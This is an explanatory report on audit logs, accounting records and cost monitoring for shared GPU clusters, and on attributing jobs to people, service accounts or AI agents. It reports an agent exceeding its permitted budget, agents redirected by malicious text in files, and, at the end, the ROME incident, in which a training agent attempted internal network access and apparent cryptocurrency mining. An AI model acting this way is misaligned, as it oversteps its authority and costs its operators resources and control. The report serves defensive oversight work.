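# Audit logs and cost monitoring for AI computing clusters

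## AI clusters and the records they produce

An AI computing cluster is a group of computers, joined by fast networks, on which many people and programs train and run AI models. Most of the calculation happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many simple operations at once. GPUs are expensive and usually scarce, so users share them through a scheduler, which is software that accepts each piece of work, decides when and where it runs, and records it. Slurm and Kubernetes are the main examples.

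Audit logs record who did what on an AI cluster. Cost monitoring compares the computing people use with what they planned or were allowed to use. The two belong together because one event often leaves traces in both. If a thief runs a job on the cluster, for instance, the audit log may show an unfamiliar login, and the month's spending may include an unplanned expense.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a reference design that divides a cluster into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. The management zone holds the scheduler and the system's logs, and only administrators may log in to it. The computing zone contains the nodes, the individual computers that do the work. The data storage zone holds files, including model weights,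 the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### An example cluster

This section's example is a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 GPUs, in 128 nodes of eight. Four teams share it and submit 2,000 jobs a day. A job is one unit of work, defined by its program and the processors and time requested for it. Usage is counted in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy, and costs $3 on this cluster.

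- 1,024 GPUs × 24 hours = 24,576 GPU-hours a day
- 24,576 GPU-hours × $3 = $73,728 a day

If every GPU were in use, the average job would use about 12 GPU-hours, or $37, but most real jobs are not close to that average. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that 95% of jobs on a 319-GPU cluster at Princeton University asked for a single GPU, while the few larger jobs took a disproportionate share of the GPU time. A day's job list therefore consists mostly of small jobs, and a handful of lines may account for most of the cost.

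### One training job, from login to charge

A researcher on one of the four teams wants to continue training a model on 64 GPUs (eight nodes) for ten hours. Each step in running this job can leave a record.

1. **Login.** The researcher connects to a login node and proves their identity with a password and a second factor. The node can record the account, the time, the address the connection came from, and whether the attempt succeeded.
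2. **Submission.** The researcher sends the scheduler a request for eight nodes and ten hours, along with the program to run. The scheduler gives the job an ID number and can record the request and the account behind it.
3. **Allocation.** The job waits until eight nodes are free. (At Princeton the median wait for a job with several GPUs was two days.) The scheduler then assigns the nodes and can record which ones, and from what moment.
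4. **Reading.** The program opens the model weights and the training data on shared storage. The file system can record which account opened which file, and when.
5. **Computing.** The GPUs run. Monitoring software on each node can record their activity, memory use, network traffic and power draw, second by second.
6. **Checkpoint.** At intervals the program writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state from which it can resume after a failure. Storage can record the new file with its owner, size and time. A checkpoint is also a new set of model weights, so this entry opens the history of another model.
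7. **Finish and charge.** The scheduler records the end time and whether the job succeeded, and frees the nodes. Billing software multiplies 64 GPUs by ten hours and by $3, and charges the team $1,920 for 640 GPU-hours, about 2.6% of the day's capacity.

Much of this recording is optional. Even the scheduler's own accounting depends on configuration, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. Slurm also starts to drop records if its accounting database stays down for too long.

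The records are most likely to have a gap where a job reads a model's files. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of safeguards, gives the logging of every file access as its example of a capability that an organisation might leave switched off because it slows the system. The burden is worse on parallel machines, since a job on many nodes may log the same event many times. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) is a draft that adapts the catalogue to large clusters, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. The draft puts the management zone first for detailed logging, then the access zone, with storage and computing last. That order makes sense for catching an intruder who wants control of the machine, but a site that follows it will have its least detailed records at the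 point where a model enters a job.

### Audit record, accounting record, telemetry, bill

The job above leaves four kinds of record, and people often call all of them "logs" or "usage data".

- An audit record is a log entry kept as evidence of who did what, to what, when and from where. NIST's *audit log* glossary entry has "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". The catalogue of safeguards lists what such a record must establish: the type of event, its time, its place, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever took part.
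- An accounting record is an entry stating how much of a resource a job held or used, kept for planning and charging.
- Telemetry is continuous measurement from the hardware. It consists of readings, thousands of them for each job.
- A bill is a sum of money charged to an account for a period. It comes from the accounting records and a price list.

None of these records can replace another, as changing one fact at a time about the 64-GPU job shows. If a thief had typed the researcher's password, the account name, the 640 GPU-hours and the $1,920 would be the same, and only the audit record of the login would differ, in the address the connection came from. If the researcher had logged in as usual but the program had hung after five hours, the scheduler would still count 640 GPU-hours and the bill would still be $1,920. Only the telemetry would show that the GPUs did nothing for the last five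 hours. If the operator gave the team a discount, only the bill would change. If someone deleted the accounting record, telemetry could not restore it, because a GPU with no program on it gives the same readings whether or not a job has reserved it.

*Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems* (2026) describes three jobs that occupied a GPU node over five days with little or no GPU activity. The jobs would have looked ordinary in Slurm's accounting data alone, but staff found them by comparing that data with measurements from the nodes. The users had chosen settings that would start their jobs early, regardless of the hardware they were given.

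Comparing the records requires a way to link them. In *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, Li, Arora and colleagues studied the MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster of 448 GPUs. They used Slurm to start measurements on every assigned node when a job began and stop them when it ended, then joined the results to the scheduler's data by job ID. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) matched readings to jobs by time and GPU, so that each sample represented one second of one GPU's time on one job. They discarded samples that they could not attribute reliably and let users opt out of collection. Both choices suit a study of energy use, but a security team would have to keep the unattributed samples and collect data from every user, since it would want to investigate activity that matches no job.

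The volume of data is manageable. Lei and colleagues report between 20 and 100 megabytes of per-second telemetry per server per day. Sheinberg and colleagues sampled ten times a second and stored about 1.5 gigabytes a day for a node with four GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster, with eight GPUs in each node, would produce about 380 gigabytes a day.

### Allocated and busy

An allocated GPU is one that the scheduler has reserved for a job. A busy GPU is one that is calculating. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduler of that name, measures allocation with a simple ratio:

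GPU allocation ratio = GPUs that jobs occupy ÷ GPUs available in the cluster

When all 128 nodes are assigned, the example cluster's allocation rate is 1,024 ÷ 1,024, or 1, even if every program is waiting for data. *Kant* gives the example of a job that holds eight GPUs but computes little because its data load slowly. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) extends the point to whole clusters, where a higher allocation rate need not mean more useful output.

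Measuring how busy a GPU is takes more care than measuring whether it is allocated, because the most familiar figure is misleading. Nvidia's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, reports the share of time in which anything is running on the chip. An Nvidia A100 has 108 processing units, and Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a program using only one of them can show as 100% utilisation. They used a finer counter, which measures how much of the chip is active, and got 29% for their cluster over ten days in which users queued for hours or days. The older SuperCloud study, by Li and colleagues, found a median of 16% across its GPU jobs, but it used readings from nvidia-smi, so the true figure may well have been lower.

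Lei and colleagues studied how a job's time divides between working and waiting. They followed 756 GPUs at an academic cluster for 31 days in early 2026 and looked at jobs of two hours or more. They counted a GPU as idle with a program loaded only if, for at least five seconds, every available measure of computing and memory activity stayed below 5% and data traffic stayed below one gigabyte per second. Their proportions give the following breakdown for the example cluster on a day when jobs hold every GPU.

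| State of the GPU | Share of job time | GPU-hours a day | Charge at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program loaded and active | 61% | 14,991 | $44,974 |
| Program loaded, idle | 15% | 3,686 | $11,059 |
| No program loaded | 24% | 5,898 | $17,695 |

The 61% is generous, since a GPU running at 6% counts as active. According to the paper, an academic cluster also does not represent industry, because its mix of workloads and habits is different. Still, the teams in the example would pay almost $29,000 a day for GPUs that were doing very little. The charge would be fair in one sense, since nobody else can use a GPU while a job holds it.

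Most of this idleness has legitimate causes. Some jobs start by downloading a large model before they use a GPU. Nearly half of the idle intervals with a program loaded came just after a data transfer between the GPU and the rest of its machine. Low activity is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing. Someone stealing computing time has every reason to keep the GPUs busy, so high activity isn't evidence that a job is legitimate.

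### Three questions, four causes

Suppose on Monday the team's manager finds the 64-GPU job in the weekend's charges and nobody remembers it. The team has to answer three questions from the records.

Login and submission records link a job to an account, but an account does not always belong to one person. It may be a service account, which belongs to a program, or an account that several people share.

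Evidence of which model a job loaded has to come from storage or from the node itself. The submitter can give the job any name, and the scheduler can run the program without recording what it opens.

*How much did the job use?* Usage can mean the GPU-hours that the job held or the part of those hours in which the GPUs did any work, and it helps to ask for both.

With those answers in hand, the manager can start to choose between four explanations.

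NIST lists accidental misconfiguration and bugs in users' own software among the frequent causes of extreme consumption on shared clusters. At Princeton, 1,043 jobs ran for less than a minute and never used their GPU, and Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that some of those users had requested a GPU by accident. These short jobs cost almost nothing. In total, jobs whose GPUs sat fully idle took 2.82% of all reserved GPU time, and most of that went to jobs of more than eight hours. On the example cluster at full allocation, 2.82% is 693 GPU-hours, or about $2,080 a day.

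An insider is someone with legitimate access who knowingly uses it for something the organisation has not approved, such as a private project. NIST's term "insider threat" also covers accidents, but this report classes those as mistakes because the remedy is a better default setting or a conversation.

A stolen credential is a password or key that an outsider has taken. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost $600,000 of credits to a stolen key and did not notice for weeks, as Woollacott reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (2026).

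The newest explanation is that an AI agent has gone outside its task. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as submitting jobs. In an experiment from *RSIGym* (2026), an AI research agent made model calls outside its permitted budget until a monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run. Ordinary access controls only partly protect against this. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents shared a Slurm cluster. Slurm kept each agent away from the other's jobs, but nothing limited what an agent's own jobs did.

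All four can produce the same entry in the accounts, showing one valid account, 640 GPU-hours and $1,920. An unfamiliar login address suggests theft, although a travelling employee also produces one. A mistake is harder to distinguish from insider misuse, because the right person logged in either way and the logs don't record intent. The manager has to infer it from the model and the program that ran. With an agent, every login and submission may be in order, and the manager can detect a problem only by comparing the job with the task the agent was given. That comparison needs a written record of the task, which none of the seven steps produces.

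## What a job submission record contains

The team's manager would probably start with the scheduler to find out where an unfamiliar 64-GPU job came from. Slurm keeps an accounting record for each job that summarises it from submission to finish. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of the requests that users and programs make to the cluster, but an investigator has to piece together a job's history from the entries.

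### How Slurm records a job

According to SchedMD, Slurm has a central controller, slurmctld, that manages the work and a program on each node, slurmd, that runs it. An optional program, SlurmDBD, handles the accounting database.

1. The researcher runs a command, sbatch, which sends the controller the request and the researcher's numeric user ID.
2. The controller applies any changes that the site's own plugins make to requests and checks that this user may run the job.
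3. The controller sends SlurmDBD one message about the job's start and another about its end.
4. SlurmDBD writes the details to a MySQL or MariaDB database. People with permission can then print the record with a command, sacct.

SlurmDBD exists partly for security. SchedMD warns that if Slurm wrote directly to the database, the commands ordinary users run to look up their jobs would also need the database password.

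One job usually produces several records. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the database holds one record for the whole job and one for each step, a part of the job that Slurm starts and tracks separately. The researcher's script runs as the batch step. Each time the script uses the srun command to start a program, such as the training program, Slurm adds a normal step.

### One record, field by field

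The record below is invented and describes the job as a whole. Its field names come from ManKier's *sacct*, an online copy of that command's manual.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 418207 | The number that links this record to other logs |
| User | jmoreau | The login name behind the request, which several people may share |
| Account | team-c | The team that pays (not the login) |
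| JobName | finetune | The user's own label for the job |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=8 --gpus-per-node=8 --time=10:00:00 finetune.sh | The full command that the user typed |
| Submit | 2026-11-20T18:12:40 | When the request arrived (a Friday evening) |
| Start | 2026-11-21T22:05:03 | When the job began to run |
| End | 2026-11-22T08:04:44 | When it stopped |
| Elapsed | 09:59:41 | Running time |
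| NodeList | node[017-024] | The eight nodes it ran on |
| AllocTRES | billing=512,cpu=512,gres/gpu=64,mem=8T,node=8 | The resources Slurm assigned, including 64 GPUs |
| State | COMPLETED | How the job ended |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | The script's exit code, then the signal that killed it, if any |

An investigator who suspects a stolen password should look first at the submit time. The job was submitted on Friday and began almost 28 hours later, late on Saturday, so the login to check is the one before the submission. If Slurm puts a job back in the queue, it resets the submit time, and sacct shows the original only if the investigator requests duplicate entries.

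Multiplying the running time by the GPU count gives 639.7 GPU-hours, which billing software could round up to the 640 on the team's bill. A site's records can easily lack the GPU count. Debian's *slurm.conf*, a copy of Slurm's configuration manual, lists processors, memory and energy among the resources tracked by default, but not GPUs. An administrator has to add GPUs under the name gres/gpu. Without that setting, the manager could still infer 64 GPUs from eight full nodes, but couldn't infer the count for small jobs that share a node, which are most of the jobs on a cluster like Princeton's. On a cluster with several types of GPU, the recorded type can also be wrong if the site tracks only named types and the user didn't ask for one.

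A job's state is COMPLETED when every process has ended and the exit code is zero. The training may still have failed, because a program can catch an error and exit normally.

The submit line gives the name of the script, finetune.sh, but not its contents. A setting called job_script makes Slurm store the script too. Another, job_env, stores the environment variables at submission, which are named values, such as file locations, that programs read when they start. Both settings work only for batch jobs and are off unless an administrator turns them on. Some sites built their own tools before Slurm had these settings. In SchedMD's *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database* (2019), a support ticket, one contributor pointed to two such script archivers and was wary of putting scripts in the database. Storing environment variables is riskier than storing scripts because people often keep passwords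 and access keys in them.

Slurm's cli_filter/syslog plugin can give a site a second copy of the request by writing each submission's options and environment variables to the system log. This copy doesn't pass through SlurmDBD, so it can survive a failure of the accounting database. However, it may differ from what the controller received if another plugin later changes the request.

### What Kubernetes records

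Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and groups containers into pods. Users and the cluster's own components create, change and inspect pods by sending requests to a central program, the API server, which also writes the audit log.

Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines several stages at which a request can produce a log entry. RequestReceived comes as soon as the request arrives, and ResponseComplete comes when the reply is finished. Panic marks a crash while the server was handling the request. Long-running requests also have a ResponseStarted stage, after the server has sent the reply's headers but before it sends the body. Opening a shell is a long-running request, so the log can show roughly how long the session lasted.

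The administrator uses a policy, an ordered list of rules, to set how much each entry contains. The API server checks each request against the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A request that matches no rule gets the level None. Suppose the researcher starts the 64-GPU job on Kubernetes as eight pods with eight GPUs each, and later opens a shell in one of the containers.

| Audit level | Entry for creating the job | Entry for opening the shell |
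|---|---|---|
| None | No entry | No entry |
| Metadata | Who sent the request, when and from which address; the job's name; whether the request succeeded | The same details for the pod, and the command that started the shell |
| Request | Also the specification as the user sent it, including the container image, the program and the number of GPUs | Nothing about what the user typed in the shell |
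| RequestResponse | Also the job as the cluster accepted it, with default values and any automatic changes | Nothing about what the user typed in the shell |

The order of the rules affects what the log records. The documentation's sample policy logs pods at RequestResponse, but a job is a different kind of object and matches only the final catch-all rule, which logs at Metadata. The entry with the researcher's name would therefore lack the image, the program and the number of GPUs. A controller, a built-in program that carries out users' requests, would then create the eight pods. The log would record those in full but list the controller as their creator. To connect the researcher with the GPUs, an investigator has to follow ownerReferences, a field in each pod's data that identifies the job it belongs to. If the administrator moved the catch-all rule to the top, the log would contain no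 specifications.

Some details in an entry come from the user's side and are easy to fake. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns readers not to trust the user agent, the field that names the program behind a request. An entry may also list several source addresses, and the sender can invent all but the last. The last address may belong to a relay inside the organisation, so it is weak evidence of where a thief was.

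The audit log also has no field for GPU-hours. Someone who wants that figure has to work it out from the pods' specifications and running times, or collect it with separate accounting software.

### Grouping Kubernetes entries into actions

A single command can trigger many further requests inside the cluster, and the audit log mixes their entries with everyone else's. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (Franzil, Armani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a three-node cluster. Each creation of a Deployment, an object that keeps a set number of identical pods running, produced an entry of about 4,700 characters for the user's request and, on average, 16 more for what the cluster did as a result. Three deletions of a namespace, a named division of the cluster, produced 408 entries.

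This volume makes simple alarms unreliable. When the researchers installed Prometheus, a common monitoring program, the installation generated at least 1,300 audit entries. They passed these to Falco, a security tool that examines entries one at a time, and it produced 389 lines of output even though the installation was ordinary.

Their own tool, K8NTEXT, sorts the entries into groups, each with one triggering action and the events it caused.

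1. A parser puts the entries in order and extracts 39 features from each, such as the type of object, the action and the groups the user belongs to.
2. A neural network reads 60 entries at a time, both forwards and backwards, and predicts which type of action lies behind each one. The windows overlap, so an entry gets many predictions, and K8NTEXT keeps the most common.
3. Rules separate actions of the same type, such as two users each creating a namespace. They match the names of objects or links such as ownerReferences.

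To train and test the network, the researchers ran 238 types of action a total of 1,155 times and labelled the resulting 18,478 entries by hand. The network reached an F1 score of about 0.98. F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true cases the network found, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 on the last portion of the data, which consisted mostly of rare and custom types of object.

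K8NTEXT accepts log entries about custom objects but doesn't group them. This weakness matters for AI clusters because popular tools for running training jobs on Kubernetes define those jobs as custom objects.

The 0.98 score also applies to the labels, not the finished groups. When no field ties entries to a particular action, K8NTEXT divides them evenly among the candidate actions, in order. This is a sensible way to reduce what an administrator has to read, but it could assign one user's event to another, so an investigator should check the raw log before accusing anyone. Franzil and colleagues also offer a compact format that omits the cluster's internal traffic and shrank their log from 64 megabytes to 186 kilobytes. A site that kept only the compact version would have no raw log to check.

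### How records get lost

When SlurmDBD stops responding, Slurm's controller holds its messages in a queue. The default limit is 10,000 messages or the result of this formula, whichever is greater:

queue limit = 2 × maximum number of jobs in memory + 4 × number of nodes

Slurm's default maximum is 10,000 jobs, so the example cluster of 128 nodes could queue 20,512 messages. If each of its 2,000 daily jobs sent six messages (a start and an end for the job, for its batch step and for one normal step), the queue would fill in about 41 hours. If the database failed at 6 p.m. on Friday, Slurm would start discarding records at around 11 a.m. on Sunday, before anyone was back at work.

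When its message queue fills, Slurm first discards messages about job steps, according to Debian's copy of the manual. If the queue fills again, it discards job start messages. Messages about finished jobs and node state changes then fill the freed space, after which the controller keeps no new messages. Start messages contain the job script and environment variables, so a long failure can erase the record of what a job ran even if the record that it finished survives.

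This can happen even while the database is running. SchedMD's *error* (2018), a support ticket, describes a cluster whose queue was full, with about 8.2 million messages waiting. The database was up but accepted no new entries until an administrator corrected the start time of one reservation. Almost all the waiting messages seemed to be about nodes going up or down. An alarm on queue length would catch a fault like this, which a check that the database is running would miss.

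The Kubernetes API server logs no audit events unless an administrator gives it a policy file. With a policy in place, the risk of losing entries depends on where they go. By default, the server writes entries to a local file one by one and holds back each reply until it has processed the entry. It sends entries to a remote service in batches, from a buffer that holds 10,000 by default, and drops new entries when the buffer is full. At 200 entries a second, the rate used in an example in the Kubernetes documentation, the buffer would fill in 50 seconds if the remote service stopped accepting entries. The server counts the entries it drops, so an administrator can set an alert on that count.

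A program's own output is even easier to lose. Helton points out in *A Guide To Kubernetes Logs That Isn't A Vendor Pitch* that logs inside a pod disappear when someone deletes the pod or the cluster replaces it. If an intruder's program crashes along with its pod, the program's output is lost unless the site has already copied it elsewhere.

### Losing evidence or stopping work

Both schedulers let a site refuse work when they cannot record it. Senator (2018), in *Tunable to set behavior when dbd.msgs is at capacity*, asked SchedMD for Slurm's option on behalf of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where discarding records was sometimes worse than not running jobs. About two weeks later, records were lost on a secure cluster in regular use, and some jobs had wrong or unknown end times. Without an end time, nobody can calculate a job's GPU-hours. SchedMD added a choice between "discard", which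 remains the default, and "exit", which shuts down the controller when the queue is full.

With "exit", the controller cannot restart while SlurmDBD is down and the queue is over its limit. Running jobs can continue, but nobody can submit new ones, so GPUs fall idle as jobs finish. On the example cluster, the loss would rise towards $3,072 an hour.

In Kubernetes's blocking-strict mode, a request fails if the API server cannot log it at the RequestReceived stage. A logging failure at a later stage doesn't make the request fail, since the server may already have carried it out. The sample policy in the documentation omits RequestReceived entries, so a site that copied the policy and switched on blocking-strict would gain nothing from the mode.

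A strict mode can block nodes' status reports as well as new jobs. Nodes send these reports through the API server, and Kubernetes starts to move work off a node when its reports stop. If the policy logs the reports, a full disk on the API server could make healthy nodes appear to have failed. The administrator can avoid this by setting the audit level for the reports to None, so that they don't depend on logging.

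For most research clusters, discarding records when the queue fills is probably better than stopping work, as long as staff get an alert well before then. A one-day gap in the records of ordinary jobs does limited harm, and Senator expected that staff could reconstruct some missing records from the surviving ones. The case for stopping work is stronger on a cluster with valuable model weights, where an intruder could wait for or cause a database failure and then work unrecorded. Even there, if the cluster stops work when it can't log, an attacker who can fill a disk can halt it.

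### Activity that scheduler records miss

A stored job script may be a single line that starts a program called train.py. Slurm keeps that line but not the contents of train.py, which the researcher can edit or delete afterwards. The program may also download more code while it runs. Similarly, a Kubernetes specification names a container image and a command but not what the program downloads later.

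Interactive sessions leave even less information. A Slurm user can reserve nodes with the command salloc and then type commands into a shell. The accounting record shows the nodes and times, but there is no batch script to store, so sacct prints NONE in place of the script. A program run from the shell gets its own step in the record only if the user starts it with srun.

Some work bypasses the scheduler. People who can log in to a node over SSH, the standard tool for remote login, can start a program there without submitting it to Slurm. SchedMD's *Step Management* describes a partial remedy, the extern step, which Slurm can create on every node of a job to track processes started outside Slurm, including those from SSH sessions. This works only for users who have a job on that node. An administrator's program on an empty node belongs to no job, so no step tracks it. In Kubernetes, a container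 that someone starts directly on a node leaves no audit entry because the request doesn't pass through the API server.

Logs from the operating system can fill many of these gaps. The Linux audit program, auditd, can record which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make, with a process number for each. It could show a download during the 64-GPU job, programs launched from a shell, and a process outside Slurm. Its entries don't normally include the scheduler's job ID, so staff have to match them to a job by node, user and time. Also, if a Python program downloads code and runs it within the same process, the log may show a connection but no new program.

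*UCloud*, a research computing platform at the University of Southern Denmark, keeps a closer record for applications that need one. According to UCloud's *Job Audit Log*, the application reports its own events, such as exporting results to a file, to a small logging service that runs beside it. The platform disables terminal and SSH access for that job so that users can't run unrecorded commands. The log still depends on which events the application's developers chose to report, and the sample entry has a job number but no user name.

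When the machines are rented, the cloud provider also logs activity in its control plane, the service through which customers create and manage their machines. Google Cloud's *Audit Logging* lists the log entries for Cluster Director, Google's service for managing AI clusters. Creating, changing or deleting a cluster produces an "Admin Activity" entry, and viewing one produces a "Data Access" entry. Google does not log a few kinds of request, for reasons that can include high volume or low value to an audit.

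These entries matter most when a thief has the organisation's cloud key and not just a researcher's password. With the key, the thief could create a second cluster that would not appear in the first cluster's Slurm or Kubernetes records. The provider's log would show the request that created the second cluster, but the jobs would appear only in that cluster's records, which the thief would control.

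## Linking a job to a person, a service or an AI agent

Slurm's record of the 64-GPU job gives the user as jmoreau and the account as team-c. The manager now has a name, but "who ran it" can mean four different parties:

- The submitting account is the login name under which the scheduler accepted the job.
- The credential holder is the person or program that presented the password, key or token for that account. (A token is a string that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password.)
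- The instructing party is whoever decided that the job should run.
- The paying team is the group that gets the bill.

When a researcher logs in and submits their own job, the account, the credential and the decision to run the job all belong to one person. Slurm records only the submitting account and the paying team, so a manager who sees Moreau's account and concludes that Moreau ran the job is assuming that Moreau also used the credential and made the decision. This assumption is wrong in several common situations.

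| Case | Submitting account | Credential holder | Instructing party | Paying team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own job | jmoreau | Moreau | Moreau | Team C |
| Shared login | teamc-shared | One of six people | Probably the same person | Team C |
| Nightly pipeline | svc-nightly | The pipeline program | Whoever wrote or last changed the pipeline | Team C |
| Stolen token | jmoreau | A thief | The thief | Team C |
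| AI agent with an employee's token | jmoreau | The agent's software | Moreau, or the writer of a text the agent read | Team C |

When several people share a login, an investigator can sometimes tell them apart by the addresses they connected from, but not if they use the same lab machine. The research computing service at the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF RCS) bans account sharing so that each user is solely responsible for everything done from their account.

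Suppose a nightly pipeline runs under a service account called svc-nightly and normally requests eight GPUs. One night it requests 64 because an engineer edited a configuration file. The scheduler lists svc-nightly as the user, as it does every night. The engineer's name is in the change history of the pipeline's code, so the pipeline should record which version of the code it ran to make the change traceable.

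A stolen token is harder to spot than a stolen password. The thief can send the token straight to the scheduler's interface without logging in, so there may be no unfamiliar login to find. The only trace may be the address the request came from, if the site logged it.

### AI agents on a person's account

Computing centres often treat an agent's job as the user's own. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, warns users that every command an agent runs uses their personal account and that they are always responsible. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells users that "The agent did it" is no excuse. These rules establish who is responsible for a job, but an investigator still needs to know whether the person or the agent chose to submit it. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy bars agents from submitting jobs without the user's explicit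 approval, partly because an agent's behaviour can be hard to reconstruct after an incident.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that deliberately runs agents under the user's identity. Each agent process has the user's ID and token, and the scheduler records its jobs as the user's. This design gives the agent no privileges that the user lacks, avoids a shared credential that could be stolen, and lets a computing centre keep its existing identity checks. By default, the user must also confirm every workflow submission.

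The drawback is that investigators can't tell from the scheduler's record whether a job came from Moreau or Moreau's agent. The platform collects separate usage figures on its agents for every user, but keeps the text of prompts and commands only for users who opt in. If Moreau had declined, an investigator might learn that the agent was active on Friday evening but not what Moreau had asked it to do.

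This ambiguity already affects a large share of the work on at least one cluster. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly four weeks in July 2026 on a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs. Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The paper sometimes credits these shares to the agents themselves, but a person who runs an agent may also submit jobs by hand, so the agents' own shares may be lower.

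People and agents shared accounts at Harvard, so the researchers had to infer which was which from activity on the login nodes. They sampled the running processes five times a second and traced each one back through the processes that started it. They labelled a process as agent-driven if its ancestors included a known agent program, and as human if it came from an interactive terminal with no agent among its ancestors. They excluded everything else. The method misses very short processes. It would probably also miss an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and sends commands over SSH, which LUMI explicitly allows, because the agent program never runs on the login node.

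Even when an investigator knows that an agent submitted a job, the instruction may not have come from the user. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes how malicious text in a log or a shared file can redirect an agent even though every command it issues is authenticated and permitted. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that current clusters check the user's identity but not whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. To find out who gave the instruction, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it acted.

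### Credentials and identities that keep the parties apart

Giving each person and program its own credential solves the shared-login problem, as long as people don't lend theirs out. If credentials also expire quickly, a thief has less time to use a stolen one. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials. It advises against static API keys, which usually last a long time and work for anyone who copies them. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted it under a new name. The draft also requires each credential to be tied to a cryptographic key, and it forbids giving the language model access to credentials, so that malicious text can't trick the model into revealing them.

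Short-lived credentials protect less on a cluster with a queue. The 64-GPU job waited almost 28 hours between submission and start. Someone who steals a token that expires in an hour could still use it to queue a ten-hour job, and Slurm would run the job the next day. Staff who revoke a stolen credential therefore also have to cancel the jobs already submitted with it.

For an agent, the record should name both the agent and the person it acts for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls the current practice impersonation, because the agent is indistinguishable from the user. It recommends delegation, in which the agent proves that it has limited permission to act for the user. Kasselman and colleagues show how to do this with OAuth, a common standard for granting a program limited access on a user's behalf. The access token identifies the agent in its client_id field and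 the user in its sub field, so a service that logs both can distinguish them. Slurm's accounting record has only one User field, so a site would have to store the agent's identity elsewhere.

Two names are not enough when agents delegate to other agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth works well when a user authorises one agent, but if that agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to record who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. South adds that several people with different permissions may simultaneously instruct an agent in a team's chat channel. No popular protocol supports this, and a single name in the sub field would misrepresent it.

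A site can go further and give each agent run its own identity. If Moreau starts one run to tune a model and another to tidy up files, administrators could then tell from the logs which run submitted a given job. But clusters tie file permissions and job limits to user accounts, and creating a new account for every run would take a lot of administrative work. A reasonable compromise is to keep the user's account, with its existing limits, and attach a run identifier to everything the agent does.

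The run identifier is most useful if every log contains it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a person must approve each email before an agent sends it. For one email, the agent's log entry has no identifier linking it to an approval, and the approval server's log for that hour is lost. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether the email broke the rule, and that it would be a mistake to report the missing record as a violation.

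An identifier is only as reliable as the program that writes it. An agent that keeps its own log can leave out an entry, so Zhao recommends a second record from a component that the agent doesn't control. On a cluster, this could be a submission service that checks the agent's credential, submits the job, and stores the run identifier next to Slurm's job ID. Gaps remain because the network traffic reaching a firewall normally carries no job ID, and *AI Identity* notes that no standard makes different organisations' logs compatible.

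### Project tags

Slurm's comment field looks like a convenient place for a run identifier. AWS Labs' *Job Tagging Strategy (Project-ID)* uses it to divide costs more finely than by team. A user adds a comment such as "project-id:llm-v2.1-pretrain" when submitting a job, and billing software later extracts it from the accounting database.

This works for billing because most people have no reason to lie about their project and a mistake costs little. If someone mistypes the tag on the 64-GPU job, $1,920 is charged to the wrong project until a colleague notices.

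The tag is weak evidence of what a job was for. The comment is free text, and Slurm doesn't validate it. AWS Labs provides a script that requires a project ID, but it checks only that the user typed something, and users can bypass it by calling sbatch directly. A thief or an agent can copy a plausible tag from an old job script. Even when nobody has faked a tag, the suggested search for version 2.1 of a model would also return jobs for version 2.10.

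A site can make the tags more reliable with a plugin that rejects a tag if the user doesn't belong to the project it names. A valid tag would then show that the user was allowed to charge the project, but not that the program did the project's work.

### The ROME incident

Researchers at Alibaba had to solve this kind of attribution problem when their own training servers started to behave like compromised machines. The paper *Let It Flow* (December 2025) describes the incident in its account of ROME, a model built to write code and carry out other multi-step tasks. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the behaviour that scores well. During each attempt, called an episode, the agent could call tools and run code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate its actions from other systems.

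Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

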